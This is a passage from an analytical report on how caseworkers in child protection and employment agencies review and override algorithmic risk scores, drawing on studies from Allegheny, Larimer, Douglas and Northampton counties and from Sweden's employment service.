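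Recalled decisions can also be unreliable, because respondents had to reconstruct how their agency would have treated a client under rules it no longer used, and they knew what REDI was meant to achieve. Someone who believes the tool made her agency fairer may remember the old practice as less generous than it was.

The subsidy also makes the tool's effect harder to isolate, because most users received the two together. An agency that spends someone else's money may pay more whatever software it uses. Petroons and colleagues acknowledge that the subsidy, the new guidelines or just hearing about REDI could have caused the changes. A comparison with agencies that received the same money without the calculator would help, but the government did not offer the money on those terms.

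Finally, each agency chose one person who knew its policies to answer the survey. This is a sensible way to learn about ceilings and eligibility rules, but it reveals little about human review. If one caseworker would enter Valerie's spending on her cats as a necessary cost and a colleague in the same agency would leave it out, the survey would record only one answer.

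## Decision records and whether overrides correct errors

The Belgian survey recorded one answer per agency about invented clients. An agency's own records cover real clients and all its caseworkers, and they usually contain both the software's recommendation and the final decision. Anyone with access to them can calculate an override rate, but cannot tell from it whether review corrects the software's mistakes.

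### Why an override rate is not enough

Suppose three offices use the same tool. Each handles 1,000 cases with two possible decisions, such as whether or not to investigate a family, and the tool gets 100 of them wrong. Caseworkers override 40 recommendations in Northgate and 40 in Millbrook. All 40 of the overridden recommendations in Northgate were wrong, but only 4 were wrong in Millbrook, where caseworkers replaced 36 correct recommendations with wrong decisions. Caseworkers in Eastfield record no overrides, but they work around the tool in 40 cases by changing the data they entered, and the tool was wrong in 30 of those cases.

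| Office | Recorded overrides | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Northgate | 40 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Millbrook | 40 | 4 | 36 | 132 |
| Eastfield | 0 | 30 | 10 | 80 |

Northgate and Millbrook both have an override rate of 4 per cent, but Millbrook has more than twice as many wrong decisions, and more than it would have had without any review. Eastfield appears to have no review, yet it does better than Millbrook.

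If caseworkers make *n* overrides and *c* of them are corrective, the number of wrong decisions changes from 100 to 100 + *n* − 2*c*. Review therefore reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are corrective, which is hard to achieve when the tool is usually right. Caseworkers who overrode 40 cases at random would correct about 4 errors, about as many as Millbrook's caseworkers did. If they corrected 12, three times as many as expected by chance, the number of wrong decisions would still rise from 100 to 116.

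The formula counts every error equally, but a child protection agency might accept several needless investigations to find one child in danger. It could then reasonably want overrides that lead to investigations, even if most of those investigations turn out to be unnecessary.

Researchers can apply the formula to a real office only if they know which recommendations were wrong. Records rarely contain this information, so Poland's low override figures are little help in judging the quality of review there. A software fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers an unusual chance to learn more.

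### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Hotline staff use it when deciding whether to screen in a report of suspected neglect. For each child in a report, the original version predicted the chance of removal from home and the chance of another report. It converted both into scores from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, staff needed a supervisor's approval to screen the report out.

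Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) said the tool had been in use since 2016 and mentioned only one prediction, removal within two years. The studies of the tool's records cover 2015 to 2019, so they may not describe the current tool or its current users.

Until February 2019, a fault gave some families the wrong score. Some database queries, such as those about a family's history with the agency, returned zero instead of the true value, so the wrong scores were mostly too low. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. Researchers later obtained both the scores staff had seen and the scores the tool should have displayed.

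Suppose the screen shows a score of 10 for two families, but only one score is correct and the other should be 15. Staff who relied on the screen alone would investigate both kinds of family equally often. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) makes this comparison for 14,475 reports from December 2016 to July 2018, adjusting for the allegations and other case characteristics. Staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in a report for investigation when its displayed score was too low than when the same score was correct, and about 4 points less likely when it was too high.

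The 2022 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compared reports that should have had the same score. Staff screened in reports whose displayed score was too low, such as a 15 shown as a 10, more often than correctly scored ones. If they had followed the displayed score, they would have screened in these reports less often. Once investigated, these families were also more likely to receive services or have an earlier case reopened, which suggests that the investigations were justified.

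Staff did take some account of the tool. After it was introduced, they screened in 77 per cent of the reports that should have required a supervisor's approval to screen out, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of the rest, down from 61 per cent.

These findings are good evidence that staff did not defer blindly to the tool, but weaker evidence that they noticed its errors. The fault could lower a score only by replacing information on a family's record with a zero, so the affected families probably had more history with public agencies. Staff may have investigated them because of that history, or because of what the caller said, without noticing anything odd about the score. The children benefited either way, but staff who did not notice this fault might also miss a different one.

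The corrected score is also only what the tool should have displayed, and it can still be a bad prediction. Whether a family later received services is a better test, but the county could observe this only for families it investigated, and its own staff also decided which families received services.

There was one hint of automation bias. For 41 reports, the tool wrongly required a supervisor's approval to screen them out. Staff screened these reports in more often than similar ones, and the reports seem to have led to services less often. This is too few reports for a firm conclusion, but we would expect this pattern if extra work discourages overrides.

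### The gap between Black and white children

From August 2016 to May 2018, Allegheny staff investigated 50 per cent of the Black children and 43 per cent of the white children in the reports they screened, a gap of 7 points. If the tool had made every decision alone, the figures would have been 68 and 50 per cent, a gap of 18 points. These numbers come from a GroupLens blog post by one of the researchers, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues repeated the calculations with an updated dataset that the county sent them in April 2022, and found that the main results held (*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, 2022).

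The tool never made decisions by itself, so researchers have to choose a score above which it would have triggered an investigation. The threshold used for these figures would have led to investigations of more children in both groups than staff investigated. Part of the 18-point gap could therefore come from the larger number of investigations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* avoids this problem by assuming that the tool would screen in the highest-scoring reports until it matched the overall share of reports that staff screened in.

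| Reports screened in | Staff before the tool | Tool alone | Staff with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 66% | 62% |
| Other reports | 59% | 51% | 53% |
| **Gap** | **9 points** | **15 points** | **9 points** |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 65% | 58% |
| Other reports | 61% | 54% | 57% |
| **Gap** | **5 points** | **11 points** | **1 point** |

Staff still had a smaller racial gap than the tool alone, but by 6 points instead of 11. The study found no sign that staff followed the score more readily for one race than the other, so selective adherence does not explain the result. The gap was smaller because staff also used information other than the score.

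Researchers have to compare decisions before and after August 2016 to establish whether introducing the tool made the county's decisions more or less equal. The comparison with the tool alone does not establish this, and the before-and-after results differ. In the table, the racial gap stayed at 9 points. The 2020 version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that screen-in rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. GroupLens cites a 2019 study in which the gap fell from 9 to 7 points.

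Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, conclude that the tool reduced disparities in screening, case openings and removals from home. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. This method gives the right answer only if the two groups would have changed in parallel without the tool. If the conclusion is right, the county's claim that the tool reduced disparities is true, and so is critics' reply that the tool alone would have produced larger ones.

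A smaller gap in screen-in rates also doesn't show whether decisions improved. Staff who disregard part of the score are correcting an error if the tool scores Black families higher because agencies watched them more closely in the past. But if some of those families really are at higher risk, perhaps because of poverty, staff may be leaving children in danger.

To study race, Cheng and Chouldechova instead compared Black and white children with the same displayed score. After the county repaired the fault, staff were 5.5 percentage points more likely to screen in a report about Black children. The difference shrank to less than 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero, once they adjusted for allegations and other case details. This makes it less likely that staff reacted to race itself. But if callers describe the same home as more dangerous when the family is Black, adjusting for the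 allegations hides that bias.

### Senior and junior screeners

Differences between individual staff members can matter as much as the tool. Cheng and Chouldechova divided Allegheny's 76 screeners into 11 senior staff, who had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the tool was introduced, 16 junior staff, who started afterwards, and 49 temporary staff. Their data covered 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019.

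Senior screeners investigated more families at every score. After adjustment for case details, the study's estimates imply a gap between senior and junior screeners of about 10 percentage points at the lowest score and 4 at the highest. The gap narrows because junior screeners followed the score more closely. Their screen-in rate rose by 1.1 percentage points with each additional point on the 20-point scale, compared with 0.8 for senior screeners.

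A family with a low score was therefore more likely to face an investigation if a senior screener took the call. Two offices could differ in the same way if one had kept its experienced staff and the other had lost them.

Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex cases to experienced screeners, which could account for some of the difference. The average displayed scores were nearly the same for senior and junior staff, but a score does not measure everything that makes a case complex. Senior screeners not only had more experience than junior ones but had also learned the job without the tool. The study examined patterns in decisions but not their quality, so it does not show which group was right more often.

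Experience made no detectable difference to how staff coped with the fault. When they did not need a supervisor's approval, senior, junior and temporary screeners all raised their screen-in rates by about 14 or 15 points if the displayed score was too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* had suggested that staff might cope with wrong scores because they had learned to read the records before the tool existed. The junior screeners had not learned the work that way, although they worked beside colleagues who had.

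### Swedish caseworkers and near-random meetings

Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, examines what happened to jobseekers when caseworkers did not follow a recommendation. Sweden's Public Employment Service uses 26 pieces of information to predict whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. The caseworker sees only a recommendation that the jobseeker either search for work independently or join a programme, such as job-search coaching or training.

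In most agencies, a simple comparison of caseworkers would be misleading. If one caseworker overrides often and few of her clients find jobs, she may make bad decisions or she may have harder cases. The Swedish booking system largely removes this problem. New jobseekers register online and choose a free time for a remote meeting without knowing whom they will meet. The agency then distributes the meetings among caseworkers at central offices that serve the whole country. Jobseekers have no personal caseworker, so the agency assigns each follow-up meeting afresh.

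Over many meetings, caseworkers should therefore see similar mixes of people. Rambjer checked this and found that jobseekers' age, education and other characteristics strongly predicted their scores but had almost no relation to how often their caseworkers deviated. If two caseworkers' clients fare differently, the caseworkers' decisions are a likely cause.

The study covers 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. Caseworkers deviated from the algorithm's recommendation in 13.5 per cent of cases on average, and some did so about three times as often. They offered a programme to 9 per cent of the people whom the algorithm would have left to look for work alone. Of the much smaller group for whom it recommended a programme, 54 per cent did not get one.

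The last figure probably overstates how often caseworkers disagreed. The data have no single entry for the final decision, so Rambjer often had to infer it from whether a programme started within three months. A jobseeker who waited longer than that for a place, or found work before the start date, could count as a deviation even if the caseworker had agreed with the algorithm.

Rambjer first examined how well caseworkers chose the people who could manage alone. Nobody can observe how someone who joined a programme would have done without it, but the booking system makes it possible to estimate this. Among jobseekers above a certain score, some caseworkers leave nearly all to search alone, while others leave fewer. Rambjer plotted the share each caseworker left alone against the employment rate of those jobseekers, then extended the line to a share of 100 per cent. That point estimates how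 the whole group would have done if everyone had searched alone, as the algorithm recommended.

With the same share of people searching for work alone, the caseworkers' choices led to a full-time employment rate 1.3 percentage points lower than the algorithm's would have. Only 20 per cent of caseworkers did better than the algorithm, though 71 per cent did better than a random choice. Doing better than chance was not enough to improve on the algorithm, just as 12 corrective overrides out of 40 would not be enough in the invented example. The caseworkers who beat the algorithm were no more experienced or better paid than the others, but they deviated from it less.

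Rambjer also compared caseworkers who deviated often with those who seldom did. Relative to no deviations, the average deviation rate lowered the share of all jobseekers in full-time work within six months by 1.4 percentage points. It also reduced their total earnings by about 3 per cent over both six and twelve months. The effect on employment within twelve months was smaller and not statistically significant. Some programmes, such as long training courses, may help jobseekers only after the study's follow-up period.

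The algorithm classified 68 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 57 per cent for random classification, and the agency replaced it in April 2023 because it performed poorly. Caseworkers who do worse than a weak algorithm might fall further behind a strong one, unless the better tool also gave them fewer reasons to override it.

### Overrides that serve another purpose

Some of the Swedish caseworkers were probably not trying to predict the same thing as the algorithm. Caseworkers had to record a reason when they departed from a recommendation for job-search coaching. The table lists their main reasons for letting someone search alone instead. The last column compares the share who found full-time work with the 55.6 per cent that Rambjer estimates for randomly chosen jobseekers.

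| Recorded reason | Jobseekers | Employment compared with a random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Already working, or about to start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| On the board of a company, so not eligible | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Already has help from another organisation | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Declined the programme | 195 | 32 points lower |

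When a caseworker learns that someone starts a job next month, she has information the algorithm lacks, and her override clearly corrects an error. When someone is ineligible because of a company directorship, she has to override the algorithm regardless of the person's job prospects. That decision follows the rules, but it counts against her when Rambjer measures how many of the people left alone found work.

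Cases where people declined a programme are more troubling, because caseworkers could have assigned them to it anyway and their low employment rate suggests that many needed help. But caseworkers can legitimately consider a jobseeker's wishes, and someone forced into a course may gain little from it.

Caseworkers also changed who received help. The algorithm recommended programmes to 16.1 per cent of immigrants and 6.6 per cent of people born in Sweden. By Rambjer's measure, this difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed it to 15.3 and 12.7 per cent, mostly by giving more places to people born in Sweden. However, where caseworkers deviated from the algorithm more often, employment was lower among people born in Sweden, with no clear effect on employment among immigrants. If the agency had judged its caseworkers only by the gap between the two groups, it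 would have missed this lower employment.

### Morning and afternoon meetings in a western US county

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where teams screen reports of child maltreatment. A supervisor and up to three caseworkers discuss as many as four reports in an hour. In December 2021 the county began showing supervisors a risk score from 1 to 20. For technical reasons, they could see it in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones.

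The study uses about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report. Haim and Vaithianathan report modest effects. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the screened-in families to a less intrusive form of assessment. They did not change their treatment of higher-risk reports, and the effects faded over time.

The evidence for these effects is weak. The paper's abstract describes a difference-in-differences design, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the tool arrived. But according to its limitations section, this design was impossible because time stamps from the earlier period were too unreliable to tell morning meetings from afternoon ones. The researchers therefore rely largely on differences between meetings after December 2021.

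Morning teams screened in 48 per cent of children and afternoon teams 37 per cent, the opposite of what one would expect if seeing the score reduced investigations. But morning teams also received a different mix of allegations and fewer children at very high risk. Statistical adjustment can remove differences that appear in the data, but not unrecorded ones such as a tendency to save difficult reports for the morning. A randomised trial such as the one in *Better Together?* avoids this problem.

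The paper's results also conflict. When the researchers compare reports by whether the team used the score, investigations fall mainly for low- and medium-risk reports. When they compare them by whether the score was available, investigations of high-risk reports rise relative to those of very low-risk ones. The first comparison has another weakness, because supervisors could choose whether to look at the score and may have done so in the cases that worried them most.

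The claim that the score had little lasting influence seems more reliable than any estimate for a particular risk level. Supervisors used the score more often over time, even as its estimated effects shrank. A county that tracked only how often supervisors opened the score would have thought its influence was growing.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found that the score predicted removal from home within two years better than the teams' decisions did. Teams could still be right to depart from it, because under state law they must judge whether a child faces an imminent risk of serious abuse or neglect, and the score deliberately leaves out the new allegation. If a doctor reports a fresh injury to a baby whose family has no history with the agency, the score may be very low, but the team should still investigate.

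### Reasons, workarounds and unexamined cases

Even good decision records reveal little about why people decided as they did. The Swedish agency required a reason for only one kind of deviation, and a caseworker can write down whichever reason seems easiest to defend. Researchers could see the smaller racial gap in the Allegheny records, but they had to ask staff whether they had intended it.

Workarounds are difficult to identify even if the agency stores every change. Swedish caseworkers may update a jobseeker's information and run the algorithm again, and Rambjer could measure how much the score changed. But the record looks the same whether a caseworker corrected an outdated occupation or altered it to get a different recommendation. To tell which happened, somebody would have to check the new entry against a document or ask the jobseeker.

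The hardest errors to find are in the recommendations that caseworkers accept. Northgate's 60 remaining errors are among 960 accepted cases, and the log does not distinguish them from the other 900 or record which cases a caseworker examined. In child protection, an agency may never learn the truth about a family it screened out unless someone reports the family again. The Swedish booking system let Rambjer estimate some outcomes that nobody could observe, but an agency that allocates clients by district or specialism cannot use that method.

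## Field experiments with similar risk scores in two Colorado counties

An agency without a near-random booking system can still create a fair comparison by randomly choosing which cases come with a score. Two counties in Colorado did this with risk scores for reports of child maltreatment. In Larimer County, children whose reports came with a score went on to have fewer hospital visits of the kinds often associated with maltreatment. In Douglas County, a wealthy suburb of Denver, researchers recorded staff meetings and found that staff hardly ever changed a decision because of a score.

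*Better Together?*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, describes the Larimer trial. They do not name the county, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer.

### How a team decides and what the score adds

Colorado requires a team to review most reports. In Douglas County, a supervisor and at least two caseworkers meet in the morning to go through the previous day's reports. For each one, they look up the family's earlier contact with the agency and the courts, read the report, and talk until they agree whether to screen it in. Larimer's teams usually have about five members, who must also agree. When a team screens out a report, the family often never learns that anyone made one.

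Before Douglas County introduced its tool, the developers calculated the scores that earlier reports would have received. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) reports that staff had screened in 46 per cent of the children with the lowest score, and only 0.3 per cent of those children entered care within two years. Staff had screened out more than 40 per cent of the children with the highest score, and 27 per cent of those children entered care within two years after another report.

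Like Allegheny's, the score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects a child's chance of removal from home within two years. The developers ranked the children in old reports by their estimated chance of removal and divided the ranking into 20 equal bands. A score of 20 therefore puts a child among the 5 per cent at highest predicted risk, but it does not mean that removal is likely. It corresponded to a 35 per cent chance of removal in Douglas County and a 48 per cent chance in Larimer. Lower scores corresponded to much smaller chances, less than 5 per cent for any score below 9 in Douglas and 14 per cent for a score of 15 in Larimer.

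Neither score reflects what the caller has just alleged, so a child with a low score may still need a visit. A family with many old reports can also score 19 when the new report describes nothing that the law counts as maltreatment, and the team should then screen out the new report.

The Centre for Social Data Analytics, a research group at Auckland University of Technology led by Rhema Vaithianathan, built both tools after building Allegheny's. The two tools use the same statistical method and predict the same outcome, but the developers trained Larimer's on about 500,000 records from across the state and Douglas's on a smaller set, mostly from the Denver area. The same score, such as 20, also corresponded to different removal rates in the two counties.

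### Hospital visits in Larimer County

The Larimer trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household first appeared in a report, a computer randomly assigned it to have a score or not, and the household kept that status in later reports. Teams looked up reports on both groups in the tool, which showed either a score for each child or no score. Managers encouraged staff to consult the tool but did not require it. Teams recorded a score in their notes for 73 per cent of the children who had one available, though some may have looked at scores without recording them.

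Grimon and Mills compare 4,681 children by whether a score was available, regardless of whether the team chose to look at it. They take outcomes from statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after the report, so that medical checks prompted by an investigation do not count as harm. One hospital visit can count in several rows of the table.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
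|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (12%) | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment confirmed by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (16%) | 0.585 |

A *p*-value of 0.068 means that if the score had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7 per cent of the time. Researchers usually require a *p*-value below 0.05, and none of the six measures meets that standard on its own. For injuries, the 95 per cent confidence interval calculated from the standard error runs from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of about 2 per cent.

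All six measures fell, however, and together they give stronger evidence of an effect. Grimon and Mills averaged them into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for other children, a gap about nine times as large. The researchers had chosen the six measures before the trial, but not this method of combining them. Other methods gave similar results, though the weakest result, from a simple count of visits, had a *p*-value of 0.10.

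Much of the effect comes from a few children. About 1.5 per cent of children without a score were among the worst 1 per cent on the index, compared with 0.6 per cent of those with one, a difference of some 20 children. Every child in that worst group scored at least 2.6 standard deviations above average, so this difference accounts for at least nearly half of the overall effect. Preventing severe harm to 20 children would be a good reason to use the tool, but an estimate that depends on so few could easily come out differently in another trial.

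It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The estimated effect was similar for the first three quarters of the children to enter the trial and close to zero for the last quarter. This may be because the hospital data ended three months after the trial, which left little time to observe harm to those children. The score's influence could also have faded over time, as Haim and Vaithianathan found with a similar score in another western county.

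The evidence on disparities is weaker than the evidence on harm. Gaps in the harm index by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by an estimated 50 to 80 per cent, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported that a joint test was highly significant, but according to a footnote in the 2026 version, that result came from a software error. Among children with below-average scores, teams without access to the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and this gap largely disappeared among teams with access. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23 children.

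The study has links to the tool's developers. Vaithianathan's centre carried out the random assignment, and Grimon and Mills describe their work as part of a research programme that she and Emily Putnam-Hornstein lead. But Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance and took the outcomes from hospital records that the developers did not have. A more practical worry is that a programming error overwrote some families' original assignments, so the researchers excluded 238 children. After an earlier draft, they also removed 544 children whose reports had gone to overflow meetings where staff did not use the tool. Both exclusions are reasonable, but a result that only just reaches significance can depend on such choices.

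### Attention to the new report

Teams with access to the score did not investigate more families or focus more on children with high scores. With or without access, they screened in high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate. If the tool reduced harm, it must have led teams to choose different children from among those with similar scores.

Grimon and Mills tested this by looking at the children teams screened out. Random assignment made the groups with and without scores alike at the start. If screened-out children fared better when the team had a score, the team had probably left fewer endangered children without a visit. Their harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower, although the *p*-value was above 0.05. When the team had a score, investigators also found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent when it had none. This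 difference is statistically significant, and the investigators did not see the scores, so they had no obvious reason to look harder.

The proposed explanation is that the score let teams focus on the current allegation. Suppose a neighbour reports concerns about a boy whose family appears in 14 earlier reports. Without a score, the team may spend much of the meeting piecing together that history. If the screen shows a score of 18, the team already knows the history is serious and can ask who has custody now, whether a new adult has moved in, and what the neighbour actually saw.

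The meeting notes give this explanation some support. Teams with access to the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time or urgency. But the words about time included "past" and "prior" as well as "new" and "current", so the increase does not show that attention moved from the past to the present. A statistical model used to predict from the notes whether a team had a score did only slightly better than guessing.

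Better evidence is that the reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Attention is scarcest in these cases. Still, the meetings did not become noticeably shorter, and Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded staff to consider the family's history.

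### Would the score have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the score determined which children were investigated, because state law sometimes requires an investigation when the score is low and forbids one when it is high. Grimon and Mills instead simulated such a group, using the children whose teams had no score. They ranked these children by the score they would have received and counted the top 30 per cent as selected for investigation, matching the share that teams investigated in the trial.

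When the team and the simulation made the same decision, the researchers used the child's actual outcome. For children investigated only by the team, the researchers assumed the child would have done just as well without the investigation. This assumption favours the algorithm, since some of those investigations probably helped. For children investigated only in the simulation, the researchers tried a range of values for how much an investigation would reduce harm.

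Even with the generous assumption, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than teams with a score, unless an investigation reduced harm by at least one standard deviation. That reduction would be about twice the gap between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The trial gives experimental evidence that teams did better with the score than without it. It only suggests that teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone, because that difference was not statistically significant.

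The algorithm's predictions were also limited because it could not read the new report. Grimon and Mills think this limitation may have helped, since staff knew they had information the tool lacked. They cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that people work well with algorithms when the people are better at part of the task and know which part. A tool that also analysed the allegation might predict more accurately but leave staff less sure of what they could add.

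Agencies could also let teams decide most cases but require an investigation at the highest scores. Without access to the score, teams screened out some children with a score of 20 whose later harm averaged almost 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. With access, that average was 0.1, so the teams had apparently already found most of the children such a rule would have caught. This comparison involves few children and has a *p*-value of 0.07. The algorithm alone did worse on fairness, because it would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams without the score did.

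### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County introduced its tool in February 2019 in a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The evaluators were independent of the developers. Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025.

Teams with a score spent about 5 per cent less time on each report, as Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises the trial. Recorded meetings in the county averaged 12 minutes per report, so the saving would be little more than half a minute. The teams were also slightly more likely to screen in high-risk reports, and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*

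It is unknown whether children became safer. The county gave access to scores by team and day, not by household, so a family's score could be available at one meeting and not at the next. If half the teams have access and a family appears in three reports, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one team sees its score. Few repeatedly reported families therefore remain in a true comparison group, which makes it hard to tell which later outcomes the tool affected. The pandemic also disrupted the trial, and Grimon and Mills judge the trial too small to detect effects on children's later lives.

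### What staff said when they saw a score

The recordings show more about how teams reviewed reports than the trial's averages do. Martin Eiermann and the three evaluators analysed transcripts of 41 meetings, covering 207 reports, held soon after the tool was introduced. The county had told teams with access to the tool to discuss each report and reach an assessment before looking at the score and taking it into account.

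In a four-week test before the trial, county staff tried seeing the score both before and after forming their own view. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that showing the score first might have saved time and reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks. But some worried that a team shown a high score would screen the report in without further thought. In the trial, staff therefore formed their own view first, the order that reduced deference in the simulated welfare office. The drawback was that teams had already reached a decision when they saw the score, and might defend it.

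Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question a score that matched its decision. When a low score followed one team's decision to screen out, a caseworker said it "sounds about right", and the team moved on. This resembles selective adherence, but the team had already decided, so the matching score may have affected only the team's confidence.

When the score did not match their own judgment, caseworkers looked for faults in the tool instead of reconsidering. They said it gave too much weight to history or particular risks, or that it lacked context. Sometimes they were right. In one case, a child's score seemed to reflect old allegations against a parent with whom the child no longer stayed overnight, while the new report concerned a step-parent. But another caseworker attributed a low score to a parent having only a single conviction or charge for drunk driving, although the tool did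 not use parents' criminal records.

Caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a team that was unsure about a complicated report took an 8 as confirmation that the case was unclear. Yet an 8 indicated fairly low risk, with a chance of removal below 5 per cent. The screen displayed these percentages, but nobody in the recordings discussed them, and Larimer's teams apparently also discussed only the 1-to-20 score. A scale of equal bands makes such scores easy to misread, because it puts a child at fairly low risk near the middle.

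Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, the team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 they looked again at cuts that nobody could explain with certainty. In the other, a score of 20 led a caseworker to alert colleagues who were already handling an earlier report about the child, so that they could investigate both reports together.

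Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to screen in reports with higher scores and found no significant association (*p* = 0.72). The estimate is imprecise because there were so few reports. Given its standard error, a score 10 points higher could be associated with less than half the odds of screening in, or with nearly double. More importantly, the test compares reports with different scores, not teams with and without access to the tool. Larimer's teams also showed no clear association between scores and decisions, yet children there seem to have benefited from the tool.

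The recordings have other limits. Staff were still new to the tool, and they may have argued more carefully than usual because they knew researchers were watching. They may also have felt pressure that they rarely mentioned. One team worried that a supervisor might overturn its decision "because of the score", and the county did plan to have managers check high-scoring reports that teams wanted to screen out.

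### What could explain the difference

The two trials differed in many ways besides their results.

| | Larimer County | Douglas County |
|---|---|---|
| When the team saw the score | After hearing the report, before deliberating | After reaching its own assessment |
| Use of the score | Voluntary | Required for teams with access |
| Staff knowledge | Knew what the tool used and predicted | Three hours' training, but some did not know what the tool used |
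| Part in the design | Developers built it around needs that staff had expressed | Staff tried mock cases and two ways of showing the score |
| Reports screened in | About 30% | Historically 60–70% |
| Random assignment | By household | By team and day |
| Main outcomes | Hospital visits | Discussion time and screening decisions |

Timing is perhaps the most attractive explanation. Larimer's teams saw the score while they still had questions to ask, so it could direct their discussion, whereas in Douglas County it came at the end, too late to do so. Voluntary use could matter just as much, since people may take more interest in a tool they choose to open. Larimer's low investigation rate is a third possible explanation. An agency that visits only three families in ten can easily miss a child in danger, so it gains a lot from choosing better, while one that visits six or seven in ten will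 reach many endangered children even if it chooses badly.

The difference in staff knowledge may partly reflect how researchers measured it. Grimon and Mills rely on the training and on conversations with supervisors, who correctly recalled that the tool only summarised history. Eiermann and colleagues listened to caseworkers talking among themselves, which makes gaps in knowledge much easier to notice. Recordings from Larimer might have contained just as many wrong guesses. Staff helped prepare the tool in both counties, so participation alone cannot explain why it succeeded in one and not the other.

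The first five rows of the table list features that could each affect how well a team uses a score. Even if each feature had only two options, there would be 32 combinations, and the trials cover two of them. The effect of one feature may also depend on another. For example, seeing a score early might help staff who understand it but mislead staff who don't. To isolate the effect of timing, a county would have to randomly assign its own teams to see the score earlier or later and keep everything else the same.

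The results in the two counties may not differ. Larimer's trial found a reduction in harm to children. Douglas County's trial could not measure harm well, so the tool there could have helped some children without anyone detecting it. Both trials also examined the teams' decisions, and neither found a large shift towards high-scoring children.

For the same reason, a team that follows the score less often is not necessarily reviewing it better. Two teams, like the invented offices Northgate and Millbrook, can depart from a score equally often but differ greatly in how many of their decisions are right. Researchers can tell from recordings whether people gave reasons for departing from a score, but not whether the reasons were good.

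Agencies that follow a score more closely can also see better results. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which investigations needed closer scrutiny. Unlike Larimer's teams, supervisors with access to the score directed more help to the children at highest predicted risk, increasing their foster care placements and services. Access changed little for the other children and reduced later reports of maltreatment. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial disparities grew. The fall in later reports may overstate the benefit, since children in foster care no longer live in the homes that people had reported.

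## Interviews and observation of review in daily work

The Douglas County recordings captured caseworkers' reasons for dismissing a score, which are rarely in decision records. Researchers who sit in an office can also see what happens around the decision, such as a screener running the tool twice with different family members entered, and can ask about it at the time.

Observation also lets researchers compare what people do with what they say. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes a call screener in Allegheny County who said that the county's risk score had never changed their recommendation. But the researchers watched the same screener switch from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score. "I have to recommend it," the screener explained, although the score was too low to make an investigation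 mandatory. An interview alone would not have revealed the score's influence, and a record of the final recommendation would not have shown that the screener had first decided the opposite.

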